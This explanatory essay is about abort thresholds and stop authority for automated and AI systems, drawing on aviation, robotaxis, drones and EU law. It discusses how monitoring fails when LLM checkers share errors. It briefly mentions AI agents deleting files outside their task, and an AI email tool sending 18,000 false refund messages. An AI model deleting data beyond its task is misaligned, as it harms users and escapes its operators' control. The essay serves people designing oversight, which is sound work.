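The second alarm raised the probability from 0.27 to 0.87 only because its errors were independent of the first alarm's. Suppose both alarms rely on the same airspeed sensor, and that when the first is false, the second is also false 60% of the time instead of 5%. Two alarms then raise the probability to only 0.36, barely above the threshold, and the value of waiting falls from 4.5 to about 0.4. If the second alarm just repeats the first, it adds no information. An operator who treats it as independent will believe that the fault is 87% likely and abort, for an expected loss of 12.7 instead of the 10.7 expected from continuing.

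AI operators are likely to meet this problem when they use one language model to check another's work and a third to confirm the result. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the mistakes models made when picking the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By the paper's estimate, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

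Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But in later tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. The average error correlation between leading models and small open ones was much lower, at 0.07, compared with more than 0.4 among the leading models. A weaker checker can therefore add useful evidence, though it also makes more mistakes. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on one set of questions, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%.

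All these studies measured judgements about text. To find out whether two alarms on a live system are independent, an operator has to test them on past faults and false alarms. A different kind of check, such as comparing an agent's summary with the files it changed, is more promising than asking another model to read the same summary.

### How the threshold moves as time runs out

The one-step rule treats the flight as a single decision, but the operator can decide again every minute, and the risks change along the way. Engineers who study "mission abort" problems calculate the whole sequence of decisions in advance. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) models a system that is healthy, defective or failed. The operator can see a failure but must infer a defect from imperfect sensor signals. The system never repairs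 itself during the mission, and it may fail during an abort because returning takes time.

After each signal, the operator updates the probability of each state and compares the cost of aborting now with the cost of continuing until the next signal and then making the best choice. The cost of continuing therefore accounts for the value of later readings. Sun and colleagues find the best choices by working backwards from the end of the mission. They also count the lost mission as part of the cost of a crash, which the one-step rule left out. In the worked example, this lowers the threshold from 0.33 to 10 / (0.4 × 110 − 0.1 × 100), or 0.29. A single alarm gives a probability of 0.27, still just below the threshold.

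Their analysis shows that there can be a point in a mission after which aborting never pays, whatever the sensors show. The worked example has such a point too. Suppose the crash risk from continuing shrinks in proportion to the flight remaining, while the trip home stays equally risky:

| Flight remaining | Crash risk if continuing | Crash risk if aborting | Threshold for aborting |
|---|---|---|---|
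| All | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Three-quarters | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |

With half the flight left, finishing is as good as turning back even if the system is certain to be faulty, and after that the operator should always finish. This point resembles V1, the speed beyond which a pilot normally takes off even with a failed engine. The result assumes that a defective system does not become less likely to fail as time passes and that the trip home never gets shorter. If many defects cause a failure early or not at all, there may be no such point.

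In a related result, Shaikh proves that an AI agent's best policy for handing over a task is a threshold that changes as the task proceeds. In the simplest version, the agent should hand over less readily near the end, because finishing the task on its own takes little effort by then. Shaikh has since tested handovers from a small coding model to a larger one, but with a fixed threshold rather than a changing one.

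Midway through a mission, it may be right to abort when a defect is fairly likely but to continue when one is almost certain. In the worked example, more evidence of a defect always strengthens the case for aborting, because *p* rises while the crash probabilities stay the same. In the model of Sun and colleagues, however, a long run of warnings also suggests that the defect is old and the system is close to failure, so it may fail on the way home too. Suppose the drone has a 50% chance of crashing if it continues and a 46% chance if it turns back. With the lost mission included, the average cost is 55 for continuing and 56 for aborting, so the operator should let it finish.

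This middle stage disappears if aborting takes no time. Sun and colleagues give the example of a paper mill, which can halt almost at once. Many AI services are closer to the paper mill than to the drone, because the company can send traffic back to the old model within minutes or hours, so a simple rule of stopping above a certain probability is probably good enough for them. An agent halfway through moving a database is more like the drone, because aborting takes time.

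### The drone case study

Sun and colleagues tested their method on a simulated drone that flies 8 kilometres to a power line in 25 minutes and inspects it for 135 minutes. Every minute the operator sees a green or a red light. The light is red 26% of the time when the drone is healthy and 90% of the time when it is defective, so one red light multiplies the odds of a defect by only 3.4. With the 2% starting probability and 0.33 threshold from the worked example, the operator would need three red lights in a row to justify aborting.

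The researchers gave a failed mission and a lost drone the same cost, 2,000 each. A crash incurs both costs, so under the one-step rule an operator with costs like these should abort only if the drone is more likely than not to crash otherwise. They compared their method with two simpler rules, one that counts recent warnings and one that predicts how long the drone will last, and with two simplified versions of their model. They simulated 10,000 missions under each of two assumptions about how defects develop.

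| | Average cost, full method | Average cost, four alternatives | Crash rate, full method | Crash rate, four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from defect to failure clusters around one value | 1,013 | 1,061 to 1,090 | 18.8% | 19.8% to 20.7% |
| Some defects cause failure quickly, others slowly | 1,116 | 1,249 to 1,295 | 24.6% | 26.8% to 29.4% |

The full method also completed more missions in both cases, so it did not avoid crashes simply by aborting more often. Its advantage was largest when defects developed at two different speeds, which the simplified models could not represent. The researchers deliberately raised the failure rates, because otherwise most simulated missions would have had no failure to compare, so the crash rates are not forecasts for real drones.

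Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 30% increased the average cost of the full method by only about 2% in the case where failure times cluster. This is probably because the operator gets a new reading every minute, so no single one matters much. But the simulation treats the errors in those readings as independent, whereas a sensor stuck on red would mislead the operator for the whole flight. For someone running an AI system, the study suggests that learning how fast faults get worse may be more useful than buying a slightly better detector.

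The calculation took nearly six hours on average but was finished before the flight. During the flight, the drone's computer only has to update the probabilities and look up the answer.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

*Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) separates decisions of risk, where the probability of each outcome is known, from decisions of ignorance, where the probabilities are unknown. An airline with decades of records usually faces decisions of risk, but a company whose new model has just deleted a customer's files is closer to deciding in ignorance, because it has too few earlier cases to estimate the probabilities.

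An operator who doesn't know the exact starting probability of a fault can still work out a range for the probability after an alarm. If the whole range falls on one side of the threshold, the operator doesn't need a better estimate to decide. Suppose the drone operator knows only that the starting probability is between 0.5% and 5%. After one alarm, the probability is between 8% and 49%, which spans the threshold, so the right choice depends on the true figure. After two independent alarms, it is between 62% and 94%, and the operator should abort wherever it falls in that range.

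An operator can also estimate how quickly damage is growing while deciding whether to abort the mission. Yang, Ma and colleagues study this approach in *Optimal condition-based parameter learning and mission abort decisions*, for systems whose sensors report how far damage has progressed. It helps when damage accumulates gradually, but would do little for an AI agent that behaves well for a month and then wipes a disk in one command.

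The AI system's own estimate of its accuracy is a poor substitute for a measured one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared eight models' apparent estimates of their own accuracy with their actual accuracy, and found overconfidence in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's apparent estimate was close overall, at 80% against an actual 78%, but for particular groups of cases it was anywhere from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. When the researchers trained one model to work out the expected costs step by step, it chose correctly in almost every test, including on a kind of task it had not trained on. When it wasn't told its likely accuracy, it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the probabilities, since the arithmetic is easy to teach.

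Published tests of AI agents provide only some of the missing numbers. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that some benchmarks record whether an agent stops in time, late or not at all, and others record its effects outside its task, but no study measures both. An operator needs both measurements to estimate the harm a missed stop would cause.

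### Whose costs, and can anyone undo them?

The threshold depends on whose losses the operator counts. Suppose a crash does 100 of damage, but the drone company pays only half and people on the ground bear the rest. The company's own threshold then rises from 0.33 to 0.67. If it pays only a quarter, its threshold exceeds 1, and the company does best for itself by continuing even when the fault is certain. Liability law and fines can correct this by making the company pay for more of the damage.

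The opposite also happens when a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane whenever it is unsure. The company avoids a crash for which it would be blamed, but the drivers behind the car are delayed. A company that ignores those delays will set its threshold too low.

Even people who bear all the consequences may weigh them differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how much a patient minds the harm of a treatment compared with the harm of the disease. A patient who minds the treatment's harm twice as much has a threshold twice as high. A doctor can ask the patient about this, but an operator with a million users has to choose a weight on their behalf.

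The formula also handles irreversible harm poorly. If the cost of a crash is 10,000 instead of 100, perhaps because the drone is flying over a crowd, the threshold falls to 0.3%. That is below the 2% chance of a fault before any alarm, so the drone should not be there even when no alarm has sounded. If the cost is infinite, any possibility of a fault justifies stopping, and the rule cannot help anyone choose between systems or alarms. It is better for the operator to make the system unable to cause such harm, for instance by keeping the drone away from crowds or not giving an agent permission to delete backups.

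Whether the stop itself is reversible matters just as much. In the worked example, an abort ends the mission, but an operator who can pause an AI agent, check it and let it resume loses much less. If the loss from a pause is 2 instead of 10 and the pause prevents as much harm, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.07, and a single alarm is enough to justify pausing.

### One fault in a whole fleet

A hundred drones running the same software may all have the same fault. This alone does not change the threshold, since aborting all of them multiplies both the losses from aborting and the damage prevented by a hundred. The threshold changes when losses grow faster than the number of drones. A company that could survive the loss of one drone but not of a hundred should stop sooner. But if the landing site can't receive them all at once and the crash risk during an abort rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the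 threshold doubles to 0.67. *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) studies the smallest version of this problem, in which limits on rescue prevent the operator from freely saving both parts of a system at once.

Waymo's robotaxis had a problem of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*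 (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

A check takes a few seconds for one car, but in a fleet the delay each check causes depends on how many other cars are waiting for an answer, and the cars did not adjust for this. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking each other, so staff might have had to move particular cars before others could leave. It suggests that this may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually paused the service in the area, told its cars to park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

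### Should the default be to stop?

When nobody can estimate the probabilities in time, the operator needs a default, and many people would choose to stop. The best argument for this is that stopping can be right for every plausible estimate. If the starting probability is between 0.5% and 5%, one alarm raises the chance of a fault to 8% or more. If a pause costs only 2, the threshold is 7%, so the operator should pause without trying to narrow the estimate. A pause also keeps the other options open. Since the operator often earns money from continuing, a default to stop also offsets some of the temptation to explain a warning away.

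The first argument against stopping at every alarm is that most alarms are false. In the 1,000 drone flights, 67 drones raise an alarm and 18 of them have a fault. Stopping all 67 prevents crash losses of 540. This costs 134 at 2 per stop, but 670 at the original 10, which is more than the losses it prevents. People learn to ignore an alarm if it often leads to needless stops. A stop may also cause problems for other people, as it did in San Francisco, where officials were asking residents to stay off the streets so that emergency crews could get through.

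Stopping by default is easiest to defend for a system such as a coding agent, which an operator can pause between steps without harming anyone. It is much harder to defend for a robotaxi in a traffic lane or a hospital model with no fallback ready. Even for a coding agent, a company that runs thousands of copies should first find out what happens when they all stop and wait for the same engineer.

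Waymo responded to the blackout by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company also said it was refining its confirmation checks to suit a larger fleet. If that means fewer checks, the cars may lose some useful caution. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it didn't say how often a check had stopped a car from making a mistake. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the old threshold was too low or the company had too few people to answer the cars' requests.

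## Deciding in advance who may stop the system

A threshold has no effect until somebody applies it. Stop authority is the recognised right to halt a system without first asking anyone. The invented rules for the coding agent gave it to the engineer on call, but the company could have chosen a manager, a committee or another program. Whoever holds it must be able to act within the time budget, see enough of the fault to judge it, and resist colleagues who want to carry on, and no candidate is best in all three respects.

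### The candidates

| | Speed | Information | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the controls | Seconds, if already paying attention | Sees the fault directly, but perhaps little else | Often low, because a superior may criticise a needless stop |
| Superior | Slower, because somebody has to report the fault | Knows more about the consequences, less about the fault | Can resist pressure from below, but often answers for the schedule |
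| Remote staff | Depends on the connection and the queue | Can compare many vehicles or sites, but see each one poorly | Away from the pressure on the spot, but not from the employer's |
| Committee | Hours or days | Can hear specialists who disagree | High if members report to different bosses |
| Machine | A fraction of a second | Only what its sensors and rules cover | Feels no social pressure, but may share the fault |

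A second language model is a risky choice for deciding when to stop an agent, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. A simple program is safer. For example, it might withdraw the agent's permission to delete files after the fiftieth deletion in an hour. Remote staff can receive too many requests at once, as happened in San Francisco when Waymo's cars all sent requests for help at the same time.

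An organisation can also give several people authority to stop the system. Suppose two people watch it, and each notices 80% of serious faults in time but wrongly wants to stop for 5% of harmless ones. If either may stop the system and their mistakes are unrelated, missed stops fall from 20% to 4%, but needless stops rise from 5% to almost 10%. If both must agree, needless stops fall to 0.25%, but missed stops rise to 36%, before counting the time they spend agreeing. A sensible compromise for many AI services is to let anyone on the team pause the system but require a second person to agree before withdrawing it permanently.

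### Captain only, or either pilot?

Pilots disagree about who should be able to reject a takeoff. Albright's *Abort Authority* describes three policies. At many major airlines, only the captain may decide, and the first officer may only announce what is wrong. Most regional airlines also let a first officer reject a takeoff he or she is flying. In most corporate flight departments with experienced crews, either pilot may call for a stop and the other must comply.

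Under a captain-only policy, everybody knows whose decision it is, but the crew loses time if the first officer sees the problem first. Albright estimates the delay in an article on his website, Code7700, by allowing one second for each step. A captain who is flying and sees the problem through the windscreen begins to stop after two seconds. If the first officer is flying and sees it while the captain is watching the instruments, the crew needs five seconds, because the first officer has to judge the problem and announce it, the captain has to look up and order a stop, and the first officer has to take in the order and act. The one-second steps are assumptions, and the captain might well notice the problem at the same moment as the first officer. Still, an aircraft typically gains 3 to 6 knots per second during takeoff, so three extra seconds add 9 to 18 knots.

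The main evidence for the captain-only policy comes from Boeing. In *A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs*, Roberson and Shontz (1992) tested 24 Boeing instructors and 24 airline pilots in a 737 simulator. The pilots faced eight situations near V1, in an order the researchers varied to offset the effects of practice. The aircraft stopped with the least runway to spare when the first officer both called for the stop and carried it out. Boeing therefore recommended that the captain do both, and many operating manuals adopted the advice, including some for other makers' aircraft.

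Van Es (2010) explains in *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* that this is thin evidence for such a widespread rule. The first officer called and carried out the stop in only six trials. An experienced Boeing captain played the first officer, and the study covered only the 737. Boeing later ran trials with a large group of crews from one airline, including real first officers, and became more confident in its advice. But van Es gives no figures for these trials, so the size of the captain's advantage remains unclear.

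Albright does not see how Boeing's result is possible, because handing control from one pilot to the other takes time. Lack of practice might explain why a real first officer would stop poorly at an airline where only captains may stop, but it does not explain the results of the six original trials. In any case, the amount of runway left measures only how well a crew stopped, so it can't be used to judge whether the crew should have stopped.

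Accidents have happened under both policies. In Philadelphia in March 2014, the first officer of US Airways flight 1702 noticed early in the takeoff that the speeds the crew needed, including V1, had disappeared from the displays. Only the captain could reject the takeoff, and the first officer said nothing because she assumed he would not continue without the speeds. He continued, then rejected the takeoff after lifting the nose, and the aircraft hit the runway hard enough to collapse the nose gear. Albright believes that a first officer trained to order a stop would have ended the takeoff at low speed. That is plausible, though the captain had also dismissed a warning she read out.

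Captains with sole authority can also stop when they should continue. On a Kalitta Air cargo flight from Brussels in 2008, a small bird caused a loud bang in one engine five seconds after V1. The engine recovered at once, but the captain rejected the takeoff, and the Boeing 747 ran off the runway and broke into three pieces. First officers make the same mistake. During a Boeing 777 takeoff from Gatwick in 2024, an experienced first officer reduced thrust on hearing the V1 call, briefly restored it, and then rejected the takeoff at 7 knots above V1. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' briefing *Rejected Take Offs* (2025) calls this inexplicable.

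Whichever policy an airline chooses, a dispute halfway through a stop is dangerous. In Michigan in 2017, a trainee captain was flying an Ameristar MD-83 beside an instructor who was formally in command. The aircraft would not lift off because part of the tail had jammed, and the trainee called for a stop at about 150 knots, after V1. The instructor objected, but the trainee had already begun stopping, and the instructor helped instead of seizing the controls. The aircraft overran the runway, and all 116 people aboard survived. US investigators concluded that a struggle for control could have been catastrophic. Similarly, a manager who disagrees with an engineer's rollback should usually let it finish before arguing, because a half-completed rollback may be worse than either version.

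The Honourable Company of Air Pilots asks airlines to write down exactly who may call for a stop and who must then carry it out, but doesn't say which policy is best. Albright would let every fully qualified first officer call for a stop and carry it out, and would reserve the decision for the captain only when a first officer has little experience and no access to a simulator. This seems the better principle for AI teams too. If a company doesn't trust its on-call engineers to pause a model at night, it should train them, because the senior person it would prefer to rely on may be asleep.

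### Levels of automation

The machine can also take part in the decision. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-point scale for the level of automation, or how much of a decision the machine makes. The table applies the scale to stopping a coding agent.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | An engineer reads the logs and decides |
| 2 to 4 | Lists every option (2), narrows them to a few (3) or suggests one (4) | A monitoring program recommends a pause |
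| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The program pauses the agent when the engineer clicks "confirm" |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it within a set time | The program pauses the agent after 60 seconds unless the engineer objects |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs people always (7), if they ask (8) or if the computer decides to (9) | The engineer learns of the pause afterwards, or not at all |
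| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Nobody can prevent the pause |

A person has the final say up to level 5. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, which may be too short to be of much use. For example, an engineer who needs ten minutes to read the logs cannot make much use of a 60-second veto.

A system may work at different levels for different parts of a task. According to Inagaki, a US National Research Council committee recommended that air traffic control highly automate gathering and analyzing information but leave most decisions to human controllers. Collision warning systems in airliners work at level 4. They instruct pilots to climb or descend, which the pilots should begin doing within five seconds, but they do not move the controls. Some combat aircraft have a level 6 system that warns the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot does not react and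 the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

The best level also depends on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated how operators and automation shut off coolant after a tube bursts in a nuclear power plant. Level 6 gave the shortest average completion time, but level 7 put the least mental load on the operators.

### A model in which authority changes hands

Inagaki also used a mathematical model to work out who should decide when an engine alert sounds during takeoff. In the model, the sensor sometimes gives a false alert. The pilot may misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and may hesitate when unsure whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions both lead to losses, which depend on the circumstances. Inagaki compares the expected losses when the pilot decides with those when the computer does.

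He proves that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the computer stops the aircraft whenever the alert sounds, and one alert in five is false. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 10, the computer's average loss is 2. The pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates one time in ten. Far below V1, plenty of runway is left, so hesitating counts as a loss of only 5 and the pilot's average loss is 0.5. Just before V1, hesitating may lead to an overrun and counts as a loss of 100, so the pilot's average loss is 10. A needless stop is also more dangerous at that speed, but even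 if it counts as a loss of 40, the computer's average loss is 8, still lower than the pilot's.

The result depends on these assumptions. If 30% of alerts were false, the computer's average loss near V1 would be 12, and the pilot should keep authority throughout. The model also covers only engine alerts. Van Es studied 135 accidents and serious incidents in which the crew began to stop after V1. Among those from 1994 to 2008, 82% of the stops were for reasons other than the engines, such as burst tyres or a wrongly configured aircraft. A computer that can judge only engine failures would be little help in these cases.

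For AI systems, the model supports automatic stops where a fault is easy to measure and does harm faster than a person can react. An automatic stop would suit an agent that deletes hundreds of files a minute, but would be a poor fit for a gradual decline in the quality of a system's answers, because a person has time to examine the decline and the measurement is less reliable.

### Should a person always have the final say?

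Many automation specialists reject any transfer of final authority to a machine. Inagaki attributes to Billings and Woods the principle that a human operator must remain the final authority, and that only the operator may decide when control changes hands. One reason is that computers fail, through broken hardware, faulty software or bad data, so if the computer has the authority, the operator has to watch it constantly as well as do the normal work. Another reason is accountability, which Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told the aviation news service The Air Current only people and organisations can have. It seems unfair to hold a pilot responsible for a decision the pilot could not change.

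William Rouse, an early researcher on automation that adapts to its user, argued in 1988 that people need a machine's help most when they have the least attention to spare. Anyone with time to instruct and supervise the machine could probably do the task without it. An operator who must always request help may therefore fail to get it in an emergency.

Laboratory evidence supports both leaving the decision to people and giving it to the computer. Harris and colleagues found that letting people decide when to switch on automation could be less beneficial than letting the computer decide if the workload changed abruptly. They also found that tired people switched it on less often. But in an experiment by Hancock, Arthur and Caird, people managed resources more efficiently when they controlled the switch. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested a clearer display and found that decisions were still less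 accurate than when authority could pass to the computer.

The two positions differ less when a person sets the machine's limits beforehand. A manager who configures a program to halt an agent after fifty deletions has made the decision earlier, with more time to think. Her authority consists of choosing the limit and being able to change it. The principle applies more strongly when the machine sets its own criteria for stopping or continuing, because nobody has approved them.

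### A human decision with little to go on

On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report, the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have shown that it was friendly, was not working. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired.

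The crew had the final say but little independent information with which to question the computer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles in general rather than the threats likely in Iraq. The crew had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms.

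A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. More control would help only if operators also received better information and training, since the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power not to fire. Giving the computer full authority would not have saved the Tornado either, because the computer had misclassified the aircraft in the first place.

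The episode also shows a limit of Inagaki's argument. A short time budget justifies giving a machine authority only if false alarms are rare enough. A minute is short enough to make automatic firing attractive, and a crew that waits too long to fire at a real missile may die. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that phase of the war, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a rare misclassification was likely to endanger one of them, and one misclassification in Kuwait led to two deaths.

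### A crew that left the machine in control

On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency systems engaged automatically, and Autoland chose an airport near Denver, flew there, landed and shut down the engines. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that this was the system's first activation in service. Autoland's automatic radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious and able to fly.

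The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots had chosen to leave Autoland in control. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned, so the final decision remained with them.

The FAA had not approved Autoland for this situation. The flight manual limits it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The Air Current explains that Garmin designed it for flights on which nobody is able to fly. Such a flight will probably crash without it, so even a moderately reliable landing system greatly improves the odds. Garmin could therefore meet lower reliability standards than those for airliners' automatic landing systems, which need two or three sets of critical equipment. Here, two healthy, trained pilots could land the plane manually, and the approval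 did not establish that Autoland was safer than that.

Autoland was also hard to supervise. The pilots could not take back some functions and leave the rest to the system. One of them said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. Garmin had designed the system partly to stop frightened passengers from interfering. The manual also did not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a bad approach and try again, which a pilot watching for a malfunction would want to know.

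The pilots may still have been right, since they knew more about their situation than outsiders do and the flight ended safely. When The Air Current published its account, they had not spoken publicly, the FAA was investigating, and Garmin said it was learning from the event. The article argues that if the landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly.

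Companies can put employees in the same position by making them responsible for an AI agent that they can only leave running or switch off completely. An employee who can withdraw one permission, such as sending emails, has a less drastic option and is likely to use it sooner.

### Companies that do not know who can stop their AI

Many organisations have not settled these questions. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, surveyed more than 3,400 professionals in 2026. Its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed it would take 60 minutes or less. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* adds that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down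 an AI system. Compare the Cloud (2026) reports that 20% of the 681 respondents in Europe could not identify who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm.

These answers do not prove that more than half of organisations are unable to stop their systems quickly, because a privacy specialist may not know what the engineers can do. On the other hand, the 32% gave estimates, not the results of drills. The question also concerned security incidents, where the need to stop is often obvious, whereas with a partial fault people may spend the first hour arguing about whether to stop.

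Managers also disagree about who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. Researchers at Wharton, a US business school, asked more than 1,000 business leaders who was responsible when an AI agent made a serious error. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter chose the employee using it, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor and about 10% were unsure. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said the senior leaders he asked about this had most often never thought about it.

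A British survey by the research company GWI found a similar split over who is responsible for decisions based on AI output. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports that 34% of business leaders considered responsibility shared, 23% assigned it to the organisation, 22% to the AI provider and 20% to the employee.

People act differently when one group is responsible for errors and another has the authority to stop the system. An employee who expects to be blamed for an interruption has a reason to wait if the risk team is held responsible for any harm from continuing. The risk team may want to stop sooner but not know how to switch the agent off.

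The Wharton study also asked how companies use AI, and the answers roughly match the levels of automation. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that 35% of managers used it for suggestions or drafts, 48% let it do work that a person must approve, and 17% let it act on its own with supervision or spot checks. When a person must approve the work, they can stop a bad action by withholding approval, provided they read what the agent proposes. A company that lets AI act on its own needs somebody who can interrupt work already under way.

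Leeron Walter, of the employee-monitoring company Teramind, described an employee at a large US retailer who had automated customer emails with AI. A mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Teramind sells software for detecting such problems, so it has an interest in publicising them. At about 3,000 false messages an hour, a company that took an hour to halt the system after noticing the fault might mislead another 3,000 people. A program that paused the emails when cancellations rose to ten times their usual number could stop them much sooner, and the employee could then check whether the rise was genuine.

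### Dissent over Starliner

People who have weeks to make a decision can consult more widely. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. The capsule leaked helium, and five of its thrusters failed during the approach, although four recovered. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should return in the capsule. Boeing argued that it was safe, but NASA's engineers could not confidently predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home.

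NASA gives its engineering and safety specialists a separate chain of command, so that a programme manager cannot simply overrule them. Employees who disagree with a decision can also take a formal dissent to a higher level. During the summer NASA officials publicly acknowledged that their experts disagreed. On August 24 the NASA officials at the final review agreed to bring the Starliner capsule back empty. The administrator, Bill Nelson, recalled that people had not brought forward important information before the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

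NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, described a less orderly process. Staff told investigators that people shouted in meetings and that managers dismissed views that did not fit the outcome they wanted. Jared Isaacman, who had since become NASA's administrator, classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. He considered the failures of leadership and decision-making more troubling than the hardware failures.

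The cautious side prevailed despite these meetings, and the separate chain of command may be part of the reason. But an organisation cannot count on caution prevailing if people stop raising objections because they expect managers to dismiss them. The safe landing suggests that the astronauts could have returned in Starliner, so the stop may have been needless. The decision was still reasonable in August, when another spacecraft was available and nobody understood the thrusters well enough to rely on them.

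AI companies that use committees for release decisions could copy the formal right of dissent. A tester with misgivings about OpenAI's GPT-4o update might have used such a right to delay it by taking the objection to someone outside the product team. That person would need the authority to hold the release.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes such duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or rank emergency patients. Article 14 requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be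 able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use these systems. A hospital with a high-risk triage model must monitor it and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think that using the model as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This applies even if it has not proved that the model is faulty. The hospital therefore needs another way to rank patients while the model is suspended.

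Neither article sets a maximum time for stopping or specifies which employee should decide. They also leave out many of the systems discussed here. An ordinary coding agent is usually not high-risk, and the EU deals with self-driving cars mainly through separate vehicle rules.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. But in May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under those dates, neither article is binding in December 2026.

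The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This outside authority is suited to risks that develop over weeks or months, so a hospital that discovers a fault in its triage model still needs someone on duty who is allowed to switch it off immediately.

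## Recognising and judging the fault

Someone with the right to switch a system off may still hesitate, because the first sign of a partial fault is seldom clear. For example, a nurse may get three odd alerts in an hour, or an engineer may find that an agent has deleted a file that wasn't part of its task. They have to work out what the sign means before they can choose what to do, and this uses up part of their time budget.

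### Four questions

A fixed order helps: is the signal real, what does the fault affect, is it getting worse, and how long is left?

The operator needs an independent source to check whether a signal is real, so the engineer should look at the disk and the log rather than ask the agent what it did.

A fault's effects depend largely on what the system can do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists three things to consider: the stakes of an agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and the agent's "affordances", meaning the tools, memory and freedom it has. Misreading a date is a small mistake when an agent is drafting a calendar entry, but it may be expensive and permanent when an agent is sending payments.

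To judge whether a fault is getting worse, the operator needs to measure how often it occurs per task, rather than in total, at two or more times. The total number of complaints may double only because the number of users has doubled.

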